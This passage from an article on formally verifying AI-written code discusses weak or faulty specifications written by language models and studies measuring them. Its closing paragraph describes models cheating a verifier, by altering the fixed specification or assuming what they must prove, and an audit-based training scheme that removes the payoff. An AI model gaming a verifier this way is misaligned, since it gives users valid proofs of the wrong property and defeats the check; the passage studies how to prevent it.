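Everything so far assumes the specification is right. Models now often write both the specification and the program, and the two can share a mistake. If a model writes program A and a midpoint specification that lets the sum wrap around, neither a wider scope nor a width-generic proof will expose the error.

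*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) measured a different fault, specifications that permit too much. The paper calls a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. Its tool proves that a specification is strong by calling the program twice on the same input and having Dafny prove, from the specification alone, that the results are equal. To prove that a specification is weak, the tool looks for a second program that also meets it, and an input on which the two programs give different outputs.

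One task is to find the fewest rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462. The tool replaced the whole program with "return 0", and Dafny still accepted it.

This specification came from a benchmark for which a language model had written two specifications per problem, one labelled strong and one labelled weak. Among the files with a single method, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. People are more reliable but also make this mistake. In a smaller benchmark with human labels, Silva and colleagues disagreed with 20 of the 218 labels, and 19 of those 20 were for weak specifications labelled strong.

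A weak specification can be correct, because some tasks have several acceptable answers. The midpoint specification is faulty even though it would pass as strong, since it allows exactly one output for each pair of inputs.

In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of fault in 13,716 results from five models. Each result consisted of a Rust program, a specification and a proof for the verifier Verus. They took the specifications that Verus had accepted and tested them for triviality, agreement with known inputs and outputs, and equivalence to a reference specification. Only 42.3% passed all three. The known inputs and outputs alone ruled out 23.6%. One function was meant to return the shortest list in a collection. Its specification required the right length but did not require the list to come from the collection, so for the lists [1, 2] and [3] it would allow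 [9].

The 42.3% probably understates how many specifications were good. A failed equivalence proof doesn't establish a real difference, and some references were suspect. Wang and colleagues selected 61 of the 762 references for review and judged 36 likely defective.

Most weak specifications seem to be mistakes rather than attempts to exploit the verifier. *Re:Form* (2025) analysed 115 failures of a small model trained to write Dafny. The specification was too weak in 60 of them and trivial in only four. Either way, the user has a valid proof of the wrong property.

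More careful methods do much better. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 write specifications and proof hints for 110 Dafny programs. Dafny verified 98.2% of the programs, and tests with known answers exposed all the faulty specifications written during the process. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark based on real Python projects, had separate AI agents search for wrong programs that would still verify against its specifications. They succeeded in 2 of 2,997 attempts. The agents may have missed some weaknesses, but the result shows that a high rate of weak specifications is not inevitable.

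Specifications can also omit a width limit. Silva and colleagues recount that CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, relied on a description of PowerPC processors that did not limit the width of a number stored inside an instruction. The proof was sound for the processor as described, but a real instruction has room for only a fixed number of bits.

### Where the author makes no difference

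If the specification is right and the solver is sound, an accepted program is correct at the proved width, no matter who or what wrote it. This holds even if every other candidate was wrong, the model was trained against the checker, or the author was malicious. Hidden errors are a concern only for someone who uses the program outside the proved scope.

AI has also made it easier to write width-generic proofs, such as Trivet's proofs for compiler rewrites, which hold at every width. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained models to write programs together with their proofs. The share of unseen tasks with a verified program rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on a set of Dafny programs and from 56.3% to 100% on *SWE-Proof*. Ordinary integers in Dafny and Python have no fixed width, so proofs about them are not limited to 128 bits.

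Their training also shows how to stop a model from cheating a verifier. The specification is fixed in advance, and an automatic audit compares it with the one in the submitted program. A program that verifies only because the model changed the specification scores lower than a genuine but incomplete proof, and one that assumes what it was supposed to prove scores lower still. The model therefore gains nothing from either trick, though it can still exploit a weakness in the original specification.
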